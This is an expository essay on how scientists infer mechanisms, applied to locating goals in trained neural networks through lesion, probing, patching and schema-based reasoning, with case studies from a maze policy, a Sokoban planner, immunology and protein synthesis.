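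Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. Then they checked whether the system still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games when damaged, 186 stopped just one, and 1,565 had no effect. (The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

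Some of the 186 transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong and for neither of the other games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding numbers, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

The pattern can arise anyway. Suppose that a transistor belongs to a circuit for subtraction, and that of the three games only Donkey Kong subtracts anything before its first frame. Damaging the transistor would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running. But a fourth game that used subtraction would also fail, and a programmer could get Donkey Kong to run on the damaged processor by rewriting its opening without subtraction. The result depends as much on which three games the experimenters chose as on the transistor. The program in memory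 determines whether the machine runs Donkey Kong or Pitfall, and the experimenters damaged only the processor.

Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, because a failure would then have pointed to that operation. They also remark that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for them. Engineers know this from designing processors. Someone who had only the lesion results would first have had to think of an adder, since a list of games that fail does not suggest one.

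### Readable information and used information

The chip also shows that recording activity without interfering can mislead. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity was strongly related to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They knew from the chip's design that none of them was directly involved in setting that brightness.

Probes carry the same risk. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between information that someone can decode from a system and information that the system uses in its later computations. They cite research showing that language models encode linguistic properties they do not need for their training task, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category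 from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Let c be the position of the coin in a level and e the position of the end, and suppose that the neurons have the activations

a₁ = e + c and a₂ = e − c

A probe that computes (a₁ − a₂)/2 recovers the coin's position perfectly. But if the next layer only adds the two activations, it receives

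a₁ + a₂ = 2e

and the coin has no influence on anything the agent does.

Ablation can give the wrong answer in the same example. If a researcher sets a₂ to zero, the next layer receives e + c, and the agent starts to react to a coin that the intact network ignored. The researcher might well conclude that the network uses the coin's position. Patching gives the right answer if it covers both neurons. If the researcher copies both activations from a level that differs only in the coin's position, the sum remains 2e and the agent's behaviour does not change. If they copy only a₁, the coin appears to matter again. So testing whether a network uses some information requires changing that information, and nothing else, everywhere the next layer could read it.

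A part may only pass along information that the system uses. Bechtel distinguishes carrying information from processing it, and suggests comparing a region with the regions that feed into it. If cells in one area respond to an illusory edge and the cells that supply their input do not, the later area probably extracted the edge. Researchers can make a similar comparison in a network by training probes on successive layers and noting the first layer where a piece of information is readable. But the result depends on the probe, because a sufficiently powerful one could find the coin in the raw pixels.

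### Necessary parts with unknown roles

When an intervention does change behaviour, the part is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect may fit several accounts of the part's role. Suppose that ablating a channel makes the CoinRun agent stop halfway through a level. The channel might detect the wall at the end, or it might drive movement to the right. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and working out what else should change, and what should stay the same, if the proposal is right. A wall detector's activity should change when someone moves the wall, whereas the activity of a channel that only drives movement to the right need not change.

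Replacing the part is a more demanding test. Jonas and Kording mention a proposal that scientists understand a brain region once they can describe its inputs, outputs and transformation accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic component. Something close to this is possible in neural networks. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), which applies decomposition and localization to deep learning, discusses work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues on how an image classifier detects curves. Cammarata and colleagues tried to describe the algorithm in terms a person could follow, and then to build it from scratch in a new network. A reconstruction that works is good evidence that the proposed operations are sufficient to detect curves, which an ablation alone could not show.

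Researchers usually localize a language model's behaviour in a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a small subset of a model's components or connections that recovers much of the model's performance on a task when preserved. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the search for circuits assumes that each of the smallest pieces performs exactly one operation. This assumption is stronger than localization needs, and it is often false for neurons and attention heads, which can respond to several unrelated features.

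It is also uncertain whether there is one circuit to find. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that different ways of analysing a network can produce different circuits for the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit that one common method finds. In the same spirit as the microprocessor study, *InterpBench* (2024) provides networks that implement known circuits, so researchers can measure how often a method finds the right parts. The weights and activations of these networks are similar to those of naturally trained ones.

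Another limitation matters most for anyone looking for goals. As of 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reported no known circuit in a real-world language model that researchers had found without first fully describing the algorithm. In the cases where they did find circuits, localization tested a hypothesis about operations that had to come from another source.

### When other parts compensate

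An ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. Hu and colleagues cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showing that after someone ablates attention heads in a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies by input. The model's weights stay fixed, but the later components receive different activations and therefore produce different outputs, some of which happen to push the result back towards normal.

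The effect of disabling a part may overstate the part's contribution as well as understate it. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once. When they destroy the same region permanently, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. The sudden silencing apparently upsets other circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes.

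One remedy is to disable the suspected backup as well. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. This suggested that either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

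But trying every combination soon becomes impractical. The 1,565 transistors that had no effect alone form more than 1.2 million pairs, and there are far more groups of three or more. Before they start, researchers need some idea of which parts might back each other up.

### The cheese-tracking channels

All of these problems arise in a well-known attempt to localize a goal, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

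Mini and colleagues first examined this behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a square they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of cases using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, its accuracy fell to 75.9%. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the circumstances.

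They also fitted the model to 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. In every network, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when it was further from the corner or a longer walk from the decision square. Straight-line distance to the cheese had a less consistent effect, with no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the main network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. They looked at pictures of the activations and picked out 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese.

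To find out whether the network uses this information, they patched the 11 channels with activations from other mazes. In 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed only 11% of the time. This is good evidence that the channels influence behaviour by carrying the position of the cheese. They probably also carry other information that affects behaviour, since the action sometimes changed even when the position was the same.

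A second comparison, over every free square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. In this comparison, Mini and colleagues also interfered equally with 11 other channels chosen at random, which is the control that Lashley's view requires.

| Channels patched | Average change in action probabilities, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
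| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect than the random ones, and only their effect increases when the cheese moves. But 70% of their average effect remains when the cheese stays in place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suggest that they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour in general. They also note that an average does not distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones, so the result at the decision squares is probably more relevant.

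Mini and colleagues then tried to steer the agent by editing the channels directly. They set a single activation in one channel, number 55, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding region of the maze. To measure this, they calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to a target square t steps away, and corrected for the length of the path:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here each p is the probability that the agent takes the correct next step, so P is a kind of average probability per step. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Errors accumulate along a path, so the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is only about 1.3% with P = 0.647 and about 2.6% with P = 0.695. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right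 corner.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred from this that their localization was incomplete and that other parts of the network, which they had not identified, also track the cheese.

The paper describes the channels as a representation of the network's goal. "Goal" can mean the place an agent is heading for or whatever makes it head there, and the evidence supports only the first meaning. Changing the channels can send the agent somewhere else, but that does not explain why it heads for the place they represent.

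Several results fit this narrower interpretation. When Mini and colleagues patched in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent tended to ignore that cheese location, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. The channels supplied a position, and something else determined whether the agent went to it.

Another experiment used the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference did not change how likely the agent was to go for it. If the difference represented how strongly the network was drawn to cheese, adding it should probably have strengthened the attraction.

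The agent's tendency to head for the corner is even harder to locate. Mini and colleagues constructed a similar difference by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. So they could strengthen the tendency but had not found the part responsible for it. A better hypothesis would have to specify where the network combines the position of the cheese with the tendency to go to the corner, and which operation there determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

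## Starting from a known type of mechanism

The maze experiments did not establish which operation determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or to the corner. A researcher can look for candidates among the many known types of mechanism that select one option over another. A mechanism schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism, with its roles left unfilled. Schema instantiation means filling those roles until the description fits a particular case.

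The researcher begins by choosing a schema whose mechanisms could produce the phenomenon and listing its roles, then looks for parts and activities that fill them, in whatever order the evidence allows. Darden argues that scientists often specify a schema a little at a time, so she considers the usual philosophical account of instantiation, supplying a value for every variable, too restrictive. A half-filled schema is useful because researchers can design the next experiment to fill an empty role.

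### One schema, filled twice

*Selection Type Theories* (Darden and Cain, 1989) gives a schema for problems of adaptation, where one thing comes to fit another. In this schema, some individuals have a property P and others lack it, and all of them share an environment that contains a critical factor F. Because of F, individuals with P benefit from interacting with the environment and individuals without P suffer. Afterwards, the individuals with P, or something associated with them, may become more common.

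Biologists have filled these roles in the theory of natural selection and again in the theory of clonal selection, which explains how the body produces antibodies. Antibodies are proteins that bind to antigens, the foreign substances that provoke an immune response.

| Role | Natural selection of peppered moths | Clonal selection of antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| Varying individuals | The moths in a wood | White blood cells called lymphocytes |
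| Property P | Dark colour | A particular binding site on the cell's surface |
| Environment and factor F | Birds that eat moths, and trees dark with soot | The bloodstream, and the properties of an invading antigen |
| Benefit | Dark moths escape the birds more often | The antigen activates the cells whose sites fit it |
| Longer-range effect | Dark moths leave more offspring, which inherit the colour | Activated cells multiply, their copies release antibodies, and some remain for the next infection |

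In the schema, the interaction and the benefit are separate conditions. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects from further away, but where insects are plentiful, every toad gets enough to eat, so a long tongue gives no advantage. A biologist who had found only that tongues vary and that long ones reach further would still lack a factor F that makes a longer tongue an advantage.

Filling one role in the schema differently produces a rival hypothesis. In 1955 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that the varying individuals were antibody molecules already circulating in the blood. An antigen would attach to a molecule that fitted it, and a cell that took up the pair would start making more of that antibody. Macfarlane Burnet kept the schema but objected that no protein was known to make a cell produce replicas of it. In 1957 he proposed that the cells themselves vary, with each making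 one type of antibody. This removed the difficulty because cells multiply.

Darden and Cain also used the schema to find a gap in an existing theory. In 1978 Gerald Edelman proposed that many groups of neurons can respond to the same signal and that the brain strengthens the groups that respond best. The groups vary in their internal connections, but Edelman had not specified which property of those connections (P) determines whether a group matches a signal, or which property of the signal (F) the group has to match.

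None of this helps if the researcher has chosen a schema for the wrong kind of phenomenon. A response fixed in advance can easily be mistaken for an adaptation. For example, when bacteria encounter lactose, it switches on genes they already have for making the enzymes that digest it. Biologists first called this enzyme adaptation because the bacteria seemed to be acquiring a new ability.

### The template theory of antibodies

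Before the theory of clonal selection, most immunologists worked with an instructive schema. In an instructive mechanism, the environment supplies an instruction, something in the organism receives it, and the organism builds a form that fits. The mechanism doesn't need variants to exist beforehand.

Immunologists had a good reason for choosing this schema. Around 1900, Paul Ehrlich proposed that cells carry ready-made side chains, each able to bind a particular toxin. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* (De Lerma Barbaro, Balkhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this idea lost support as researchers discovered how many antibodies an animal can make. Karl Landsteiner and his colleagues obtained antibodies against almost any synthetic chemical if they first attached it to a carrier protein. No animal's ancestors had met these chemicals, so the body seemed unable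 to hold antibodies for them in advance.

In 1930 Friedrich Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed that the antigen acts as a template that guides the order of amino acids in the antibody. Ten years later Linus Pauling also treated the antigen as a template, but he proposed that every antibody starts as the same shapeless protein and that the antigen guides only how it folds.

Pauling's version suggested an experiment that would make little sense under a selection schema. If folding around an antigen is enough to make an antibody, a chemist should be able to make one without an animal. Pauling and Campbell reported doing so in *The manufacture of antibodies in vitro* (1942). They treated an ordinary protein from cow's blood with alkali in the presence of a dye, then slowly neutralized the alkali. They reported that the resulting solution behaved like an antiserum specific to the dye.

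The template theory apparently required the antigen to stay present for as long as antibodies were forming, which made the rapid rise in antibody levels hard to explain. It also did not adequately explain why the body remembers an earlier infection or why it spares its own substances. Clonal selection could explain both. Cells that multiplied during the first infection are still there for the second, and Burnet suggested that cells which react to the body's own substances die before they mature. His theory also had the testable implication that each cell makes one type of antibody, and Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg reported evidence for this in 1958.

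Whitney and Tanford (1965) later tested the folding idea directly in *Recovery of Specific Activity after Complete Unfolding and Reduction*. They took fragments of rabbit antibodies that bind a chemical called DNP, unfolded them completely, broke the sulfur bonds that hold them in shape, and let them refold with no DNP present. The protein that stayed in solution recovered between 14% and 24% of its specific binding. If the sulfur bonds had re-formed at random within each chain, only about one molecule in 1,575 would have returned to its original structure. Whitney and Tanford also refolded fragments of non-specific antibody protein in a large excess of a DNP compound, and these gained no detectable ability to bind it. The information that makes an antibody specific is in its sequence of amino acids. These results contradict the theory behind the 1942 experiment, although that experiment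 used a different antigen and procedure.

The body does not need a separate gene for each antibody. This answers the remaining objection, that the body could not store so many antibodies in advance, which had made the template theory attractive. An antibody combines heavy and light chains, so 6,000 genes, 3,000 for each type of chain, could produce 9 million combinations. In 1976 Susumu Tonegawa showed that developing immune cells also rearrange segments of these genes, which adds variety.

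Immunologists had abandoned a selection schema because they could not see how to fill one of its roles, the supply of variants. The role turned out to be hard to fill, but not impossible. This is a weakness of the method, because an empty role may mean either that the researcher should keep looking or that the schema is wrong, and the schema gives no way to tell which.

### Where schemas come from

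One source of schemas is the history of science. A researcher can take several theories that share a structure and drop the details that differ, as physicists can do with waves in water, sound and light. Burnet argued by analogy with Darwin, and Jerne referred explicitly to Ehrlich's discarded theory. Schemas also come from similar mechanisms in the same field or a neighbouring one. If neither source helps, Darden notes, a scientist can sketch the roles a mechanism would need and look for the parts later, as Watson did in 1952 when he drew RNA between DNA and protein without knowing what happened at that stage.

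The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing scientists at work in four leading molecular biology laboratories. In *How scientists think*, he counted 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings. Nearly all came from within biology, whereas stories about discovery tend to feature distant analogies, such as the atom as a small solar system. In 40 of the 99, the scientists compared two things within the same organism, and in 57 they drew on a different organism. The other two, one of which compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare, served to explain a point to colleagues.

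Scientists used 23 of the analogies to form a hypothesis, and they tended to draw these from other organisms. Someone studying a gene in the malaria parasite, for example, might find a similar gene in clams and propose that the two do the same job. Computers did much of the searching. In 31 of the 57 comparisons with other organisms, the scientists found the match through similar gene sequences. In *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, Dunbar and Blanchette add that scientists' analogies often rested on shared structure rather than superficial resemblance.

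Dunbar also found that the scientists rarely remembered these analogies when he interviewed them after a meeting. Histories that rely on memoirs and published papers may therefore miss most of the close analogies and keep the few vivid ones. But Dunbar counted how often scientists used each kind of analogy, and one distant analogy could matter more than fifty close ones. Molecular biologists also have an unusually good supply of close cases to search.

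For someone studying a trained network, the nearest equivalent of another organism is another network whose mechanism researchers already understand. Human desire is a much more distant source. It may still suggest a good schema, but the analogy lends less plausibility to a hypothesis based on it.

### Schemas for goals

At least four schemas are available for hypotheses about a network's goal.

| Schema | Roles | What it predicts inside the network |
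|---|---|---|
| Search over plans | Representation of the situation; model of what each action leads to; rule for choosing which options to explore; value that selects a plan | Activations represent later actions or outcomes before the agent acts, including some options it then drops. Changing the value changes the choice of plan but not the predicted outcomes |
| Learned rules with no represented end | Detectors of situations; a response to each; a way to settle conflicts between responses | Activations represent the situation and the next action, but nothing represents a destination. Redirecting the agent requires changes to many separate responses |
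| Pursuit of a feature that went with reward | Detector of the feature; connection from the detector to action | Some component follows the feature even where it no longer brings reward. Editing that component redirects the agent |
| Imitation of a character | Representations of kinds of character; cues that select one; connection from the character to what it would say or do | The same components are active when the model reads about such a character and when it behaves like one. Changing the character changes many aims together |

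The search schema is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by acting on a goal. Let s₀ be the present situation and T(s, a) the situation that the network predicts after action a. For a plan consisting of actions a₁ to aₙ, the network would work out

s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

and carry out the plan with the highest value V(sₙ) among those it had explored. In this schema the goal is in V. If a researcher could replace V and leave T alone, the agent would have the same knowledge of the game and a different aim.

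An agent might get through most CoinRun levels without any of this by following a rule such as "jump if there is an obstacle ahead, and otherwise move right." Nothing in its network would represent the end of the level, and the agent would resemble the bacteria that respond to lactose. In a third schema, the agent would detect the wall at the end of the level and approach it because the wall was always near the coin in training. The channels that track cheese in the maze network could be the detector in this schema.

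Imitation applies mainly to language models, which first learn by predicting text that people have written. Predicting a character's words well requires some grasp of what that character is trying to do. If a model later behaves like a certain character, its apparent goal may come along with the character's other traits. A researcher who looked for a component specific to that goal could then miss the explanation.

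A long enough list of rules could reproduce the behaviour of any of the other three types, so the evidence for distinguishing them has to come from the steps between input and action. The types can also combine. A search could score its options with a detector for some feature that correlated with reward, and a model that imitates a character could search for plans that achieve that character's goals.

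### A network that plans its moves

The search schema has been tested unusually thoroughly in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure. Its three layers have 32 channels each and run three times before every move, and the network carries activations over from one move to the next.

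Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store planned moves. Most path channels correspond to a single direction, and the rest combine several. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

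The network builds these plans with kernels, the small sets of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels start paths next to each box and each target, and others extend them. In a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. In an idealized version of the process, the network first marks square 1, because the box is there, and square 5, because a push from there reaches the target. One round of extension adds squares 2 and 4. A second round adds square 3 and joins the two halves, whereas extending the path from the box alone would take four rounds.

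The same kernels remove bad branches. Walls produce negative activations, which the kernels spread back along a path that hits a wall. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a junction and later hit a wall. The negative activation weakened the path as far back as the junction, and another branch grew from there until it met the path coming from the box. When two good routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, and the route with the stronger activation is kept.

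Several interventions support this account. Taufeeque and colleagues first erased the information that selected channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture of the game.

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
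| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Taufeeque and colleagues removed equal numbers of channels in the last two rows, so the difference between those rows is not just due to how much they removed. They also edited both the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different next move, and this worked 88.1% of the time. Editing the agent channels alone worked 53.2% of the time. They attribute the lower rate to cases where the agent was pushing a box and the agent channels did not matter.

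Other experiments tested the operations that build a plan. When the researchers made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a planned move had lost more than half its activation next to a negative value. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. Removing the kernels through which two directions suppress each other left both routes active. The description also enabled the researchers to repair a failure, which few descriptions of a network have done. The network had failed on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide, but multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve ones up to 25 squares wide.

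The results fit some roles of the search schema better than others. The path channels and eight channels that mainly mark targets represent the situation and the plan. The extension kernels supply much of the model of what actions lead to, since they mark where each push would take a box and stop at walls. They also favour going straight over turning, which partly fills the role of choosing what to explore.

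The value is harder to determine. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, not because it scores them higher, even though each step in training reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the network two unfinished routes to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When both routes had two squares left to fill, the network took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter. Someone who had only watched the network play would probably have listed "prefers short solutions" as part of its goal.

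Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and they describe the path activations as its learned value function. They show convincingly that the network plans, but their claim about value is weaker because the same activations represent the routes and decide between them. A researcher therefore could not replace the value function without changing the plans, which the schema suggests should be possible. The network's goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be encoded largely in the kernels that start paths at target squares. A researcher looking for a separate component that scores outcomes would overlook these kernels.

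The account still leaves one role unfilled, because it does not explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Small changes to the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. A natural next experiment would be to strengthen or weaken the path of one box and see when the agent turns to another.

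The researchers found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights. But all of these networks had the same architecture and played the same game, so another kind of network might fill the roles differently or need another schema.

### Mechanisms of an unlisted type

One such case is a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes in repeated rounds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes it as refining a draft solution. On Sudoku, its answers improve over 16 rounds, and copying the main internal state from a later round into an earlier one slightly improves the answers. None of the four schemas for goals describes this well, because the network need not lay out separate plans and choose between them.

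A researcher who knew only the search schema might still apply it to this network. A probe can detect from the network's activations whether a draft breaks the rules of Sudoku, with about 90% accuracy in the final round, and the researcher could easily take this information to be the value that scores each plan. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions their probes had found, the effect was about the same as removing random directions. So there is no good evidence that the network uses this information to score plans.

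Adding refinement to the list of known types would solve the problem for this network but not in general, because the list cannot include a type that nobody has thought of. Darden and Cain themselves think it likely that some theories are unique and belong to no recurring type. Biochemists who studied protein synthesis started from a schema for chemical reactions that had no role for nucleic acids, and filling its roles more carefully would not have added one. They learned that the schema was incomplete when their experiments found RNA that it had no role for. A component that clearly affects a network's behaviour but fits no role is a similar sign that the schema is incomplete, although it does not show what the right schema would be.

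## Building from known modules and reasoning from step to step

A scientist who has no schema for a whole mechanism can still work on part of it, and Darden describes two strategies for doing so. Modular subassembly means building a hypothesis from known types of component, such as a receptor or an enzyme. Forward and backward chaining work at a finer grain, inferring the next or previous step from a known one. Chaining requires the least prior knowledge, because a scientist can begin after learning something about any stage. Even in a cycle, a scientist can start from any stage that can be isolated.

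In *The Product Guides the Process* (2017), Darden, Pal and colleagues name two clues used in chaining: activity-enabling properties, which make a later activity possible and so help in reasoning forward, and activity signatures, which are traces of an earlier activity and so help in reasoning backward. The bases of DNA, for example, have shapes and weak charges that let each form hydrogen bonds with its complement. When Watson and Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, they could see at once how a cell might copy it. The strands would separate, and complementary bases would line up along each one to make two identical helices. Reasoning backward, a biologist who finds two molecules held together by weak hydrogen bonds can infer what kind of bonding took place earlier.

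Neither clue is conclusive. A property shows what a part could do, not what it does, and different activities can leave the same trace.

### Protein synthesis from both ends

In the 1950s two groups of scientists approached protein synthesis from opposite ends. Biochemists began with the finished protein. Strong covalent bonds hold its amino acids together, and forming them takes energy. According to *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022), the prevailing theory was that the enzymes that digest proteins also build them by catalyzing the reverse reaction. Calculations of the energy required counted against this theory, and experiments on tissue slices showed that synthesis consumed ATP. Some step before the bonds formed therefore had to store energy from ATP in an intermediate.

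Researchers could not find that step in slices of tissue because they could not separate the slices into working components. In Paul Zamecnik's laboratory, Philip Siekevitz ground up rat liver and measured how much radioactive alanine, an amino acid, ended up in protein. He then divided the mixture into fractions. No fraction could make protein by itself, but synthesis returned to its original level when he recombined the microsomes (membrane fragments carrying ribosomes) with the liquid left after he removed the heavier material. The liquid therefore had to contain something essential to synthesis.

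In 1955 Mahlon Hoagland reported a reaction that supplied the missing intermediate:

amino acid + ATP → amino acid~AMP + pyrophosphate

An enzyme attaches the amino acid to AMP, a piece of ATP, by a high-energy bond (~). This was the kind of step that reasoning backward from the finished protein suggested. The next discovery was a surprise. In 1957 Hoagland, Zamecnik and Mary Stephenson reported that the amino acid then moves to a small RNA molecule, now called transfer RNA:

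amino acid~AMP + transfer RNA → amino acid–transfer RNA + AMP

To find out whether this was a step on the way to protein, Hoagland loaded the RNA with radioactive amino acids, removed the free amino acids and the ATP, and added the RNA to microsomes. Most of the radioactivity quickly moved into protein, even when many nonradioactive free amino acids were present. If the radioactive amino acids had come off the RNA before entering the protein, the others would have heavily diluted them.

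The roles in the biochemists' schema show why RNA did not fit. Darden writes the schema roughly as follows:

reactants + energy + enzymes → high-energy intermediate + enzymes → product

These roles cover the source of material, the source of energy and the catalyst. They can explain how any two amino acids join, but not why a protein has its particular order of amino acids. RNA determines that order. It contributes no atoms to the finished protein, so it is neither a reactant nor a product. Its effect shows in the sequence of amino acids, not in the bonds between them, and a biochemist reasoning back from a single bond had no reason to consider the sequence.

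Molecular biologists began with DNA and the question of what determines the order of a sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) explains that Crick used genetic "information" to mean the precise determination of a sequence. Early in 1955 he circulated a note criticizing Gamow's idea that amino acids fit into holes in DNA. He could see nothing on a nucleic acid that would distinguish valine from similar amino acids such as leucine. But DNA did have a specific pattern of sites for hydrogen bonds, so Crick proposed adaptors, small molecules that would each carry one type of amino acid and form hydrogen bonds with the matching bases. A separate enzyme would join each type of amino acid to its adaptor. Crick inferred the adaptors and enzymes from the properties of DNA, without direct evidence that either existed.

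Hoagland first heard of this at the end of 1956, when Watson visited and told him that transfer RNA was Crick's adaptor. Crick was slower to accept it. He had expected an adaptor of about three bases, whereas transfer RNA seemed to have about sixty, so he suggested that enzymes cut it into smaller pieces. Hoagland and Lucy Comly reported in 1960 that they had found no evidence of this. Crick had correctly worked out what an adaptor needed to pair with the template, but an enzyme also had to recognize the right adaptor, and Zamecnik pointed out that it could hardly do so if the adaptor were only three bases long.

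Darden describes the two groups as meeting in the middle. But according to Fry's history, Hoagland and Zamecnik worked without a guiding theory, and Fry found no record of anyone setting out to test Crick's hypothesis. This does not contradict Darden, who claims only that scientists could have reasoned this way, but it does limit what the case can show. Backward chaining explains why an energy-rich intermediate was worth looking for, but the discovery of transfer RNA depended on having a working extract that researchers could take apart.

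### Old modules and a new one

Modular subassembly works in biology partly because evolution reuses components. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, gives the example of homeobox genes, which control the development of the front and back of a fruit fly's body. Common ancestry gave biologists a reason to look for similar genes in mice and humans, where they quickly found almost identical DNA sequences.

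A known module may need different connections in a new mechanism. Bacteria keep the genes for digesting lactose switched off with a repressor, a protein that sits on the DNA just before those genes. Lactose changes the repressor's shape so that it falls off. A biologist might guess that a repressor also controls the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan. But bacteria need those genes when tryptophan is scarce, so tryptophan should help the repressor attach to the DNA, not make it fall off. This was right but incomplete. Biologists had to add a second control, attenuation, to explain the remaining results, and the lactose mechanism does not have this control.

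The discovery of a new module can make whole families of hypotheses possible. By 1970 the sequence DNA → RNA → protein was textbook knowledge. That year biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. It explained how retroviruses, whose genes consist of RNA, insert them into a host's DNA:

RNA → DNA → RNA → protein

Crick's 1958 statement of the "central dogma" allowed transfers of information between nucleic acids and ruled out only transfers out of protein. But a hypothesis in which RNA changed DNA was much easier to propose once biologists knew of an enzyme that could do it.

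In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues proposed such a hypothesis. They reported that the bacterium *E. coli* seemed to produce useful mutations more often when its environment required them. In one mechanism they suggested, a cell would make varied RNA copies, detect which one succeeded, and use reverse transcriptase to write that copy into its DNA. Nobody found how the cell could detect success, and later research showed that reverse transcriptase was not involved. In 1998 Edward Steele and colleagues also used reverse transcriptase as a module, proposing that viruses carry RNA copies of antibody genes to the germ cells, where the enzyme writes them into inheritable DNA. Darden calls this "a wild idea" and notes that it had received little support.

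Reverse transcriptase made Cairns's last step plausible, but the hard part was detecting which RNA had succeeded, and no known module did that. Someone assembling a hypothesis from modules should therefore give most attention to the step that no known module performs.

### Diagrams with black boxes

Darden, Lipika Pal, Kunal Kundu and John Moult built this advice into diagrams of genetic diseases. Each diagram starts with a genetic variant and ends with a disease or a raised risk of one. Rectangles show what has changed at each stage, and ovals between them name the activity or module that turns one change into the next. A black box marks an unknown part of the mechanism, and a question mark inside it means there may be no mechanism to find. For instance, a variant that is statistically associated with a disease may only lie near the variant that causes it. Colours indicate how confident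 the researchers are in each step.

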